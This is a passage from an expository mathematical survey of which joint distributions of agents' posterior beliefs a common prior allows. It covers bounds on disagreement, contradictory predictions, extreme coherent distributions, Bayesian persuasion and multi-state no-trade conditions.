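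The trading bound is too weak here only because it overestimates the stock that the mediator needs. The difference S − B has the same distribution as the number of heads in 2k tosses minus k, and the calculation with coins gives the exact average stock:

k · C(2k, k)/2^(2k+1).

With 16 agents, k = 8 and √(k/8) = 1, but the mediator needs only 0.786 units of stock. He earns 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the scheme makes a small profit. With 14 agents, he earns 0.7 but needs 0.733 units.

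The exact cost also improves the general bound. For any distribution of posteriors, n independent copies are infeasible if g > C(2k, k)/2^(2k+1), where k = ⌊n/2⌋. For posteriors of a and 1 − a, g is 1/2 − a, so this condition rules out exactly the same cases as Arieli and Babichenko's result. Selling to half of the agents and buying from the other half is therefore enough to detect every infeasible case with these posteriors.

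### Why an odd agent comes free

The table groups each even number with the next odd one because the same information structure reaches the limit for both. In this structure, 2m + 1 fair coins are tossed, the state is high if most land heads, and each of the 2m or 2m + 1 agents sees a different coin. If an agent sees a head, the state is high when at least m of the other 2m coins also landed heads. With five coins, this happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely results for the other four, so her posterior is 11/16 = 0.6875. An agent who sees a tail has a posterior of 0.3125. These are the most extreme posteriors in the table for five agents.

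With four agents, no one sees the fifth coin. That coin decides the state when the other four are evenly split and otherwise has no effect. Showing it to a fifth agent doesn't affect the others, since each still sees only her own coin, and the new agent's posterior is as informative as theirs. In the earlier example with three coins and two agents, we could likewise show the unseen coin to a third agent.

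Suppose three agents have independent posteriors, each either 1/4 or 3/4. As in the two-agent case, the state must be high when any two of them have the higher posterior and low when any two have the lower one. At least two of the three always have the same posterior, so the three posteriors together reveal the state. If a fourth agent's signal is independent of all three, it is also independent of the state, and she learns nothing about it. To give her any information while keeping the posteriors independent, we would have to make at least one of the other three less well informed.

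As with two agents, adding independent noise to each signal produces the less extreme posteriors.

### Beliefs with more than two values

When posteriors can take more than two values, Arieli and Babichenko's theorem uses the share of agents at each value. In the high state, the average share of agents with posterior x must be x/p times its overall average, and in the low state it must be (1 − x)/(1 − p) times that average. These averages are fixed even if individual agents have different distributions of posteriors. As before, a distribution of the shares is feasible exactly when it is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution that puts weight p on the high-state averages and 1 − p on the low-state averages.

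If the posteriors are independent and identically distributed, the counts have a multinomial distribution, and the condition is again necessary and sufficient. Arieli and Babichenko note that it may be hard to check when there are many values, because there is no longer a simple order from the smallest share to the largest. But we can write it as a linear program with one unknown for each possible set of counts. With 100 agents and three values, there are 5,151 sets of counts, compared with about 5 × 10^47 combinations of posteriors. The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of values. With ten agents and ten values, there are already 92,378.

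The result for two values also gives a sufficient condition for other distributions when p = 1/2. Any distribution with mean 1/2 that lies between a and 1 − a is a mean-preserving contraction of the one that puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint. Adding independent noise to each agent's signal preserves feasibility, so n agents can have independent posteriors with any such distribution if a is at least the limit in the table. For example, three agents can have independent posteriors with any distribution that has mean 1/2 and lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

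He and colleagues give a general condition that also allows the agents to have different distributions. As with two agents, they represent each optimal information structure by a region that its projections determine uniquely, but the region now lies in an n-dimensional cube. Independent posteriors are feasible if and only if, for some optimal structure, each agent's distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of her distribution in that structure. This condition is convenient for constructing feasible distributions, but proving that a distribution is infeasible would require considering all such regions, which have no simple description for three or more agents.

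A large class of regions is known to give optimal structures. A region belongs to this class if the state is high exactly when h_1(s_1) + … + h_n(s_n) ≥ 0 for some bounded functions h_i of the agents' signals. With two agents, no other regions give optimal structures, but He and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Kemperman that others do with three or more. Kellerer showed in 1993 that these others are limits, in a certain sense, of regions in the class.

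Two structures in this class show that the two-agent contraction theorem has no direct counterpart for three agents. In the first, each agent sees one of three independent fair coins, the state is the majority result, and each posterior is either 1/4 or 3/4. In the second, each agent sees an independent uniform number u_i, and the state is high if u_1 + u_2 + u_3 ≥ 3/2. Each agent's posterior ranges from 1/8 to 7/8, and its average distance from 1/2 is 5/24 ≈ 0.208.

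Neither distribution is a contraction of the other, because the first has a larger average distance from 1/2 and the second has a wider range. Since both structures are optimal, no feasible distribution is a spread of both. For two agents with identical, symmetric distributions, the uniform distribution is feasible and is a spread of every other feasible one. For three agents, the uniform distribution is still a spread of every feasible one, but it is not feasible itself, and no feasible distribution is a spread of all the others.

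The exact limit is therefore harder to find even for simple families. Suppose that three agents have independent posteriors that are uniform between c and 1 − c. Applying the integral test for contractions to the structure with the sum of three numbers shows that these posteriors are feasible if c is at least 1/8. The scheme that sells to agents in the top third of the distribution and buys from those in the bottom third earns (1 − 2c) · 6/9 and needs at most 5/9 of a unit of stock on average, so the posteriors are infeasible if c is below 1/12. We can't tell from these two arguments whether the posteriors are feasible when c is between 1/12 and 1/8.

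## How far apart can feasible beliefs be?

Ann can be certain that a company will default while Bob puts the probability at 0.1, but a common prior limits how often this can happen. The limit depends on whether we measure disagreement by the average squared difference between the posteriors, their covariance, the average gap between them, or the chance of a large gap. The distribution with the greatest disagreement can also depend on the measure.

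### The squared difference

As before, let θ be 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state. Arieli and colleagues treat random quantities as vectors and use the average of a product as the inner product. The squared length of θ − p is then its variance, p(1 − p), and the squared distance between x_1 − p and x_2 − p is E(x_1 − x_2)². By the calibration identity,

E[(x_i − p)(θ − x_i)] = 0.

So the vector from 0 to x_i − p meets the vector from x_i − p to θ − p at a right angle. By Thales' theorem, x_i − p therefore lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to θ − p. At one end of this diameter the agent knows nothing, and at the other she knows the state. Both agents' posteriors lie on the same sphere, and no two points of a sphere are further apart than its diameter, so

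E(x_1 − x_2)² ≤ p(1 − p).

Stanisław Cichomski found the same argument independently in 2020.

If Ann learns the state and Bob learns nothing, the average squared difference between their posteriors is p(1 − p), where p is the prior. With a prior of 0.3, that is 0.21. In the original example with accounts and payment records, the lenders' posteriors differ by 0.5 for 32 of the 100 companies, so the average squared difference is 0.08.

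Essentially no other arrangement reaches the limit. The two posteriors must be at opposite points of the sphere, which means that x_1 + x_2 equals 1 + p in the high state and p in the low state. Neither posterior can then be below p in the high state or above p in the low state. A posterior strictly between p and 1 would therefore occur only in the high state, and one strictly between 0 and p only in the low state. Calibration rules out both, so each posterior is 0, p or 1. Only the choice of which lender learns the answer can still vary, and it can be made at random for each company.

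### Covariance and correlation

The covariance of the posteriors is the inner product of x_1 − p and x_2 − p, so the sphere limits it too. Let R be the radius, so that R² = p(1 − p)/4, and let u_1, u_2 and w be the vectors from the centre to x_1 − p, x_2 − p and θ − p. All three have length R. Since x_i − p = u_i + w, expanding the inner product gives

Cov(x_1, x_2) = ½|u_1 + u_2 + w|² − R²/2 ≥ −p(1 − p)/8.

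Equality holds when the three vectors add up to zero, so that the two posteriors and the state form an equilateral triangle around the centre. When p = 1/2, the bound is −1/32. Arieli and colleagues show that a distribution on four points reaches it, given here for 80 companies:

| Posteriors (Ann, Bob) | (1/4, 1) | (1/4, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
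| Defaults | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Ann's best guess is right for 60 of the 80 companies. Bob learns the answer for exactly the 20 companies she gets wrong, and his posterior stays at 1/2 for the other 60.

*Coherent distributions* gives the smallest covariance for every prior. It is −p(1 − p)/8 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3, no information structure can produce the triangle, which requires x_1 + x_2 to equal (1 + 3p)/2 in the high state and 3p/2 in the low state. A posterior above 3p/2 could occur only in the high state, so it would have to be 1. That is impossible because the sum is less than 1 in both states when p < 1/3. Both posteriors would therefore be at most 3p/2, and their sum at most 3p, which is less than the (1 + 3p)/2 required in the high state. The smallest covariance for p below 1/3 is −[p(1 − p)/(1 + p)]². Exchanging the states gives the result for p above 2/3, which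 is the same formula with 1 − p in place of p.

A distribution on three points, which Dubins and Pitman introduced, attains the minimum for priors up to 1/3. For any d between 0 and 1, it is:

| Posteriors (Ann, Bob) | (1 − d, 1 − d) | (0, 1 − d) | (1 − d, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | (1 − d)/(1 + d) | d/(1 + d) | d/(1 + d) |
| State | high | low | low |

The prior is (1 − d)/(1 + d). In the low state, exactly one agent learns that the state is low.

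The correlation between these posteriors is −d. Each is 0 with probability q = d/(1 + d), and they are never both 0, so their covariance is −(1 − d)²q². Each has variance (1 − d)²q(1 − q), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives −q/(1 − q) = −d. The correlation can therefore be as close to −1 as we like, even though the covariance is never below −1/32. Take d = 0.9 and 190 companies. Both posteriors are 0.1 for the 10 companies that default. For 90 others, Ann's is 0.1 and Bob's is 0, and for the last 90, Ann's is 0 and Bob's is 0.1. The correlation is −0.9, but the covariance is only about −0.002 because both posteriors are always close to the prior of 1/19.

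Posteriors can also have a strong negative correlation when they stay close to the prior. If the two states are equally likely (p = 1/2) and each posterior is either 0.51 or 0.49, the agents need to agree only 2 per cent of the time, which gives a correlation of −0.96. According to Burdzy and Pitman, examples by Dawid and colleagues show that every correlation above −1 is possible for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

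### The average gap

Dubins and Pitman's 1980 inequality implies that

E|x_1 − x_2| ≤ 2p(1 − p).

Telling Ann everything and Bob nothing again reaches the limit. When p = 1/2, this bound follows from the one for squares, because an average absolute value can't exceed the square root of the average square. For other priors, this bound is stronger. With p = 0.1, for example, it limits the average gap to 0.18, while the bound for squares only limits it to 0.3.

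A bet like those in the no-trade condition proves it. Let M be the larger of the two posteriors. Since |x_1 − x_2| = 2M − x_1 − x_2, it is enough to show that M averages at most p(2 − p). Suppose each agent buys g(x_i) units of a good worth θ, at a price of x_i per unit, where

g(x) = min{1, (1 − p)²/(1 − x)}, with g(1) = 1.

As before, each agent breaks even on average. Two inequalities relate M to the agents' gains and losses:

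1. In the low state, the agents lose Σ_i x_i · g(x_i) in total, and M ≤ p² + Σ_i x_i · g(x_i). This holds because M · g(M) ≥ M − p², which is clear if g(M) = 1 and otherwise reduces to (M − p)² ≥ 0.
2. In the high state, they gain Σ_i (1 − x_i) · g(x_i) in total, and M ≤ 1 + (1 − p)² − Σ_i (1 − x_i) · g(x_i). This holds because the term for the larger posterior is at most 1 − M and the other term is at most (1 − p)².

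When we average over both states, the gains and losses cancel, which leaves E[M] ≤ (1 − p)p² + p[1 + (1 − p)²] = p(2 − p).

This kind of proof applies linear programming duality. *Coherent distributions* uses the same method for the covariance when the sphere argument gives the wrong answer.

### The chance of contradictory beliefs

When d is less than 1/2, the probability that two posteriors differ by at least 1 − d is at most 2d. Jim Pitman found a short proof of this bound.

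If the gap is at least 1 − d, one posterior is at most d and the other is at least 1 − d. Suppose first that Ann's is the low one. By calibration, the state is high and x_1 ≤ d with probability at most d · Pr(x_1 ≤ d). Likewise, the state is low and x_2 ≥ 1 − d with probability at most d · Pr(x_2 ≥ 1 − d). One of these must happen whenever Ann's posterior is at most d and Bob's is at least 1 − d, so

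Pr(x_1 ≤ d and x_2 ≥ 1 − d) ≤ d · [Pr(x_1 ≤ d) + Pr(x_2 ≥ 1 − d)].

The same inequality holds if we swap the agents. Since d < 1/2, no posterior can be both at most d and at least 1 − d, so the four probabilities on the right add up to at most 2. The total is therefore at most 2d.

The exact limit, which Krzysztof Burdzy and Soumik Pal proved in *Contradictory predictions*, is slightly lower:

2d/(1 + d).

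The three-point distribution reaches it, because its posteriors are either equal or 1 − d apart. With d = 0.1 and 110 companies, both lenders' posteriors are 0.9 for the 90 that default. For each of the other 20, one lender's posterior is 0.9 and the other's is 0. The posteriors differ by 0.9 for 18.2 per cent of companies, while the easy bound allows 20 per cent.

Part of the proof is simple. If the default rates in two groups of companies differ by at least 1 − d, then at most a fraction d of all the companies in the two groups can belong to both. To see this, let a companies be only in the first group, b only in the second, and s in both. The gap is largest if all a default and none of the b do. If t of the shared companies default, it is then

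(a + t)/(a + s) − t/(s + b).

This is linear in t, so it is largest at t = 0 or t = s, where it equals a/(a + s) or b/(s + b). Neither exceeds (a + b)/(a + b + s), the fraction of companies in only one group. The overlap is therefore at most d/(1 + d) times the sum of the two groups' sizes. If no posterior appears in more than one contradictory pair, adding these overlaps gives the limit of 2d/(1 + d).

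The difficulty is that one of Ann's posteriors may contradict several of Bob's. Burdzy and Pal transform the information structure step by step, reducing the number of posteriors until each agent has only two, while keeping the chance of contradiction essentially as high.

Burdzy and Pitman show that if one agent knows everything the other knows, the probability of a contradiction is at most d, about half the limit in the general case. The probability equals d if the prior is d, Ann learns nothing and Bob learns the state.

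The limit is close to 2/3 when d is just below 1/2, but jumps to 1 at d = 1/2. It reaches 1 when p = 1/2 and Ann learns the state while Bob learns nothing, because their posteriors then always differ by exactly 1/2.

The limit of 2d/(1 + d) holds for any prior. The three-point distribution has a prior of (1 − d)/(1 + d), and exchanging the states gives a distribution with a prior of 2d/(1 + d). Mixtures of the two reach the limit for every prior in between, so when d = 0.1 it can be reached for priors from 2/11 to 9/11. Burdzy and Pitman left the exact limit for other priors open, but the bound on the average gap restricts it. With a prior of 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.095, so the probability that posteriors differ by at least 0.9 is at most 0.095/0.9, or about 0.106.

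No single distribution maximizes the chance of a large gap at every threshold. If one did, its average gap would be the integral of these limits over all thresholds, which is about 0.689. But the average gap is never more than 0.5.

### Contradictions between independent beliefs

Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that two agents' independent posteriors differ by at least 1 − d with probability at most 2d(1 − d), and proved this when each agent has at most two possible posteriors. The posteriors reach this bound if each is independently 1 − d with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise, and the state is high exactly when neither is 0. For d = 0.1, the bound is 0.18, slightly below the 0.182 possible without independence.

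Cichomski and Petrov (2022), in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture*, proved the general case by turning it into a counting problem. They work with graphs, but we can describe the argument with an n × n table of 0s and 1s. A cell is chosen at random, Ann learns its row, Bob learns its column, and the state is high if the cell contains 1. Their signals are independent, and their posteriors are the row total and the column total divided by n. Cichomski and Petrov prove that if k is more than n/2, these totals differ by k or more in at most 2k(n − k) of the n² cells. Setting k = (1 − d)n gives the bound of 2d(1 − d).

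To prove this, we sort the rows and the columns from largest total to smallest. Then, for some s between 1 and n − k + 1, the total of row s is less than k plus the total of column s + k − 1. If no such s existed, the first n − k + 1 rows would contain at least k(n − k + 1) more 1s than the last n − k + 1 columns. These extra 1s would have to fit in the first k − 1 columns, but those rows have only (k − 1)(n − k + 1) cells there.

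Because of the sorting, no row from s onwards can have a total k or more above that of any column up to s + k − 1. The same argument with rows and columns exchanged excludes another block of cells. In every case, at most 2k(n − k) cells remain.

The proof extends the result to all independent beliefs by approximating the information structure with large random tables. Each cell contains a 1 with probability equal to that of the high state given the corresponding pair of signals. In a large table, the row and column totals are almost certain to be close to what the posteriors require.

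### Higher powers of the difference

Arieli and colleagues call a sender "polarizing" if she wants to maximise the average of |x_1 − x_2|^a for some a > 0. A larger a puts more weight on large gaps. When p = 1/2 and a is at most 2, the bound for squares implies that this average is at most 2^(−a). She achieves this maximum by revealing the state to one agent and telling the other nothing.

For a = 3 this gives 1/8 = 0.125, but the three-point distribution with d = 1/3, which also has a prior of 1/2, gives ½ · (2/3)³ ≈ 0.148. *Coherent distributions* finds the maximum for every a. Telling only one agent remains optimal until a reaches about 2.2575. Above that, the maximum is the largest value of

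(1 − d)^a · 2d/(1 + d),

which the sender gets from an equal mixture of the three-point distribution and its mirror image. The best d is the positive solution of a·d² + (a + 1)d = 1. For a = 3 it is about 0.215, so the posteriors differ by 0.785 about 35 per cent of the time, and the average is 0.171.

For large a, the best d is close to 1/a and the maximum is close to 2/(e·a). *Coherent distributions on the square* had already proved this limit by a combinatorial argument.

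### More than two agents

With n agents, some pair is more likely to disagree strongly. Cichomski and Osękowski (2024), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, prove that for d < 1/2 the highest and lowest posteriors differ by at least 1 − d with probability at most

n · d/(1 + d),

or 1 if this is greater than 1. Their proof also gives a new derivation of the limit for two agents.

The limit can be reached in an example with d = 0.1 and 220 companies, half of which default. The lenders sit in a circle, and each is assigned 10 defaulting and 10 non-defaulting companies of her own. Each lender learns which of her own companies default. She receives misleading signals about the next lender's 20 companies, so her posterior is 0.1 for those that default and 0.9 for those that do not. For all other companies, her posterior is 0.9 if the company defaults and 0.1 if it does not. She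 therefore has a posterior of 0.9 for 100 companies, and 90 of them default, as calibration requires. For every assigned company, one lender knows whether it defaults and the lender before her has a posterior that is off by 0.9. With five lenders, some two lenders therefore have posteriors 0.9 apart for each of 100 companies, and with eleven lenders this holds for all 220.

The limit on the average difference between the highest and lowest posteriors is less regular. Cichomski and Osękowski (2021), in *The maximal difference among expert’s opinions*, found the exact values:

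| Agents (n) | Largest average difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 |
| 4 | 7/2 − 2√2 ≈ 0.672 |
| 5 or more | (n − 2)/(n − 1) |

For five or more agents, the circle reaches this limit if d = 1/(n − 1). Every company then belongs to some lender, and the difference is always 1 − d.

Dubins and Pitman's inequality also covers n agents, whose highest posterior is on average at most p(n − p)/[1 + p(n − 2)]. This bound is reached when one agent learns the state and the other n − 1 all receive the same signal in the high state. In the low state, one of those n − 1, chosen at random, receives that signal too, and the rest learn that the state is low. With p = 1/2 and five agents, the signal leads to a posterior of 0.8. The highest posterior is therefore 1 in the high state and 0.8 in the low state, for an average of 0.9.

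### What a sender can achieve

Each of these limits determines how much a sender can gain by choosing what several receivers learn. Arieli and colleagues use the term *first-order persuasion* for the case where each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and her own action, so she acts on her own posterior alone. The sender's payoff depends on all the actions, and therefore on all the posteriors. The sender chooses a feasible distribution P to maximise the average of some function v(x_1, …, x_n).

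This average is linear in P, so if P is a mixture of two other feasible distributions, one of them is at least as good for the sender as P. The set of feasible distributions for a given prior is compact, so as long as v has no downward jumps in the limit, some extreme point is optimal and the sender needs to consider only the extreme points.

With one receiver, each extreme point has at most two posteriors, so the sender never needs more than two messages. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that with two receivers, each receiver would have at most two posteriors at any extreme point. Arieli and colleagues disproved this, as did Theodore Zhu independently.

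In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023) avoid listing the extreme points by dividing the sender's problem into two steps. The sender first chooses each receiver's distribution of posteriors, then how to correlate the posteriors within each state. The second step is an optimal transport problem, a well-studied type of problem about the best way to match given distributions. This approach solves cases where the sender cares about the beliefs in only one state, as when a manager wants some members of a team to stay optimistic if the news is bad. Researchers had previously solved only a few kinds of problem, such as those with quadratic payoffs or two actions, and each needed its own method.

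### Extreme points as chains

*Coherent distributions on the square* characterises the extreme points for two agents, allowing mixtures of distributions with different priors. A distribution P is extreme if and only if P determines the probability of the high state at each pair of posteriors and the two states' distributions cannot be split into smaller calibrated parts with different proportions.

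To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose two different measures f and g could each be the high-state part of P. They have the same marginals, so P + f − g is also feasible, with high-state part f and low-state part P − g. P − f + g is feasible for the same reason, and P is halfway between these two distributions.

If P has finitely many points, the two conditions imply that they form a chain. Neighbouring points share one agent's posterior, no posterior belongs to more than two points, and the chain never closes into a loop. The state alternates between high and low along the chain, except that it may be uncertain at the ends. The four points of the distribution with the smallest covariance form such a chain. In another example from the same paper, scaled here to 112 companies, the posteriors are (1/8, 1/4) for 48 companies, (1/2, 1/4) for 8, (1/2, 3/4) for 8 and (7/8, 3/4) for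 48. These groups contain 6, 8, 0 and 42 defaults respectively, so the outcome is uncertain only in the two end groups.

Long chains can be optimal for simple objectives, as *Coherent distributions* shows. Let p = 1/2, and suppose the sender wants to maximise

E(x_1 − x_2)² − (N − 1) · E(x_1 + x_2 − 1)²

for some whole number N. She likes the posteriors to differ but dislikes their average moving away from 1/2. By calibration, if S = x_1 + x_2 − 1, this objective equals

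1/(4N) − N · E[S − (θ − 1/2)/N]²,

so it is at most 1/(4N).

We can build an optimal chain by tossing 2N − 1 fair coins. Let K be the number of heads, and let the state be high if K is even. Ann learns only which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains K, and Bob learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, …, {2N − 1} contains it. The sum of their posteriors is then 1 + 1/(2N) in the high state and 1 − 1/(2N) in the low state, as the maximum requires. With N = 2, this is the four-point distribution above. With N = 3, it has six points, with probabilities 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32.

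### A chain with no end

An extreme distribution can also have infinitely many points. Arieli and colleagues construct one for every prior by adapting Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game. In that game, two players' computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent, so she can't tell whether her last message or the reply to it was lost. In the adapted version, neither agent is ever certain of the state.

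In a simpler example, Bob can be certain in one case. Let K equal k with probability e^(−1)/k! for k = 0, 1, 2, …, and let the state be high if K is even. Ann and Bob learn the same kinds of overlapping pairs as in the coin example, except that the pairs continue forever.

| K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | high | low | high | low | high | … |
| Probability | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.015 | … |
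| Ann's posterior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/6 | … |
| Bob's posterior | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | … |

The prior is (1 + e^(−2))/2, or about 0.568. To show that the distribution is extreme, we start at the first point, where the state must be high because Bob's posterior is 1. That point already supplies all the high-state probability consistent with Ann's posterior of 1/2, so the state must be low at the second point. Continuing in this way determines the state at every point. If the distribution were a mixture of two feasible ones, both would need the same states, and calibration would fix the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring points. For example, Ann's posterior of 3/4 requires K = 2 to be three times as likely as K = 3. Both distributions would therefore be identical to the original.

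Arieli and colleagues also use their construction to show that a limit of extreme points need not be extreme. They move the points of the chain closer and closer to the diagonal, where the agents' posteriors are equal. The limit has more than two points, all on the diagonal. Agents whose posteriors are always equal are like a single agent, and an extreme distribution for a single agent has at most two points, so the limit is not extreme.

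### Zero area, and the question of atoms

An extreme distribution can have infinitely many points, but Arieli and colleagues prove that all of its probability lies in some set of zero area. Suppose part of the probability in one state had a density over a region with positive area. We could apply the earlier exchange around the corners of a rectangle within that state alone, moving a little probability from one pair of opposite corners to the other, and both agents would remain calibrated. The exchange would also work in the opposite direction, so the original distribution would be halfway between two other feasible ones and therefore not extreme. The formal proof uses a 1965 theorem by Joram Lindenstrauss on measures with given marginals.

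A distribution can spread probability along a curve, which has zero area, without having any *atoms*, or points with positive probability. In their 2020 paper, Arieli and colleagues did not know whether an extreme distribution could lack atoms. Cichomski and Osękowski constructed extreme distributions without atoms in their 2023 paper, *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms*.

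Choose a number r between 0 and 1. In the high state, the two posteriors are equal. In the low state, Bob's posterior is t(x) when Ann's is x, where

t(x) = 2 · min{x, r − x}.

The graph of t is a tent that rises from 0 to r and falls back to 0. For each x between 0 and r, the high state has relative density x/(1 − x) and the low state has relative density 1, so Ann's posterior is x and she is calibrated. In the low state, two of Ann's posteriors map to each of Bob's, but t also doubles the length of every interval. These effects cancel, so Bob's posterior is uniform between 0 and r in the low state, like Ann's, and he is calibrated too.

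We can follow a chain here too. Ann's posterior x leads through the low state to Bob's posterior t(x), which leads through the high state to Ann's posterior t(x). The next step leads to t(t(x)). For almost every starting point, this sequence spreads evenly over the interval from 0 to r. In dynamical systems theory, the uniform distribution is therefore called *ergodic* for the tent map. If we could split the distribution into two different feasible parts, the low-state distribution of Ann's posterior in each part would have to stay the same under the tent map. The uniform distribution is the only one with a density that does, so the parts would have to be proportional to the whole. A similar argument shows that the distribution can't be divided between the two states in any other way.

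The prior is 1 + r/ln(1 − r), which takes every value strictly between 0 and 1 as r varies, so extreme distributions without atoms exist for every such prior. According to *Coherent distributions*, it was still unknown in 2024 whether such a distribution could be the only optimal choice for some sender.

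## What changes with more than two states, or when more than the beliefs is specified?

So far each posterior has been one number, the probability of the high state. Suppose instead that a company can default, be taken over or survive. A posterior is then a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. Calibration requires each probability to average to the prior probability of its state, and for one agent this is still sufficient. For two agents, the inequalities that characterize the two-state case are no longer sufficient.

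### Two agents and three states

Call the states A, B and C, and consider these 15 companies:

| Row | Ann's posterior (A, B, C) | Bob's posterior (A, B, C) | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 3 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 3 |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 2 |
| 6 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 3 |

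If we look only at the probabilities of A, the joint distribution is feasible. For example, both agents are calibrated if one company in row 3, two in row 4 and two in row 6 are in state A. The table keeps the same rows if we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, so the joint distributions for B alone and for C alone are also feasible.

But the requirements for the three states cannot all be met at once. In row 3, Ann rules out B and Bob rules out C, so both companies must be in state A. Ann's posterior requires three companies in state A across rows 3 and 4, which leaves one for row 4. Bob's posterior requires two across rows 1 and 4. Ann rules out A in row 1, so both would have to be in row 4, which can have only one.

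With two states, we only had to place the defaults, because the remaining companies were the non-defaults. With three, we have to place two kinds of company in the same limited space, so the network would have to carry two goods through shared pipes. The max-flow min-cut theorem covers only networks that carry one good.

### Bets on many states

Morris found a condition for finitely many states and finitely many combinations of posteriors. Let g_i(x_i, k) be the amount that a mediator pays agent i if her posterior is x_i and the state turns out to be k. A negative amount means that she pays him. The bet is fair if, at each of her posteriors,

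Σ_k x_i(k) · g_i(x_i, k) = 0.

A joint distribution P is feasible for some prior if and only if all fair bets satisfy

Σ_x P(x) · max_k Σ_i g_i(x_i, k) ≥ 0.

The maximum is the most the mediator might have to pay the agents in total, given their posteriors. If it is negative on average, he makes an expected profit no matter which states occur with which posteriors, and no information structure allows that. Morris's proof for two states also works here.

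With two states, every fair bet is a trade of some amount of the same good at a price equal to the agent's posterior. With K states, there are K − 1 independent fair bets at each posterior, so the mediator can also vary which states he bets on.

In the example, he can buy one contract per company from each agent. The contract pays him 0 if the state she gives probability 0.4 occurs, 1 if the state she gives probability 0.6 occurs, and 2 if the state she rules out occurs. Its fair price is 0.6, so he spends 15 × 1.2 = 18 for all 15 companies. In rows 1, 3 and 5, the two contracts together always pay 2. In the other rows, they pay at least 1. He therefore receives at least 6 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 21, a guaranteed profit of at least 3.

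*Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade* (Corrao and Morris, 2021) extends the condition to infinitely many states, provided the set of states is compact. The payments must then be continuous functions of the state and the posteriors.

### When each agent's belief concerns a different event

The problem is easier if the agents' beliefs concern different events, exactly one of which will occur. Suppose that n bidders take part in an auction that one of them will win, and let x_i be bidder i's probability, given her signal, that she will be the winner. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* shows that a joint distribution of x_1, …, x_n is feasible for some prior if and only if the bidders' average posteriors add up to 1 and, for all measurable sets C_1, …, C_n,

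Σ_i ∫_{C_i} x dP_i(x) ≤ Pr(x_i ∈ C_i for at least one i).

By calibration, the left side is the probability that the winner's posterior lies in her own set. This can't exceed the probability that at least one bidder's posterior lies in that bidder's set.

The proof of sufficiency uses Border's theorem, a 1991 result on the chances of winning that an auction rule can give each type of bidder. The flow argument shows why conditions on sets are enough, however many bidders there are. In the network, each combination of posteriors supplies an amount equal to its probability, and bidder i's posterior x_i demands x_i · P_i(x_i). Each auction counts only towards the winner's total, so the network carries a single good.

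Suppose that three bidders have independent posteriors, each either h or 2/3 − h with equal probability, where h is above 1/3. At least one posterior equals h with probability 7/8, so taking C_i = {h} for every bidder gives 3h/2 ≤ 7/8, or h ≤ 7/12. An auction reaches this limit if each bidder's valuation is independently high or low with equal probability, and the prize goes to a random bidder among those with the highest valuation. A bidder with a high valuation then wins with probability 7/12, and one with a low valuation wins with probability 1/12.

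If the bidders' posterior probabilities of winning are common knowledge, they must add up to 1. With two bidders this is Aumann's theorem, because one bidder's probability of losing is her probability that the other wins. The restriction on correlation is also reversed, because posteriors about mutually exclusive events can't be too positively correlated. For example, the bidders can't always have equal posteriors that are uniform between 0 and 1, because they would sometimes all be almost certain of winning.

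### A separate distribution for each state

Now suppose the analyst also sees which beliefs go with which state, so that she has one joint distribution for each state. In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli and colleagues prove that feasibility then places no restriction on how the agents' posteriors vary together within a state. Let P_i^k be the distribution of agent i's posterior in state k, and P_i her overall distribution. The given distributions are feasible for the prior p if and only if, for every agent i and state k,

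dP_i^k(x) = [x(k)/p(k)] dP_i(x).

This is the same reweighting as in the one-agent construction. We can again produce the beliefs by drawing a combination of posteriors from the distribution for the actual state and telling each agent her own. Her inference depends only on how often she would receive that posterior in each state, so correlation with other agents' posteriors doesn't affect it. The condition makes these frequencies correct.

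In the two-state example, 50 of 100 companies default, and each lender's posterior probability of default is either 0.9 or 0.1. Each lender must therefore have a posterior of 0.9 for 45 of the companies that default and 5 of those that do not. Any table with these totals is feasible. The rows below show the least and the most agreement possible in each state.

| | Both at 0.9 | Only Ann at 0.9 | Only Bob at 0.9 | Both at 0.1 |
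|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, least agreement | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Default, most agreement | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No default, least agreement | 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| No default, most agreement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

We can combine either row for the companies that default with either row for the others. An analyst who has both tables only needs to check each lender's totals. An analyst who has only the sum of the tables must check whether any two permitted tables add up to it. For example, if the posteriors are independent, the lenders disagree about 50 companies. They can disagree about at most 10 companies in each state, so no two permitted tables add up to that distribution.

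The analyst might see the beliefs in only one state, k. Arieli and colleagues show that a distribution of agent i's posterior x in that state is possible if and only if, for every other state j, the average of x(j)/x(k) is at most the prior ratio p(j)/p(k). The average can be below the prior ratio because the agent may have other posteriors that rule out k, and the analyst never sees those posteriors.

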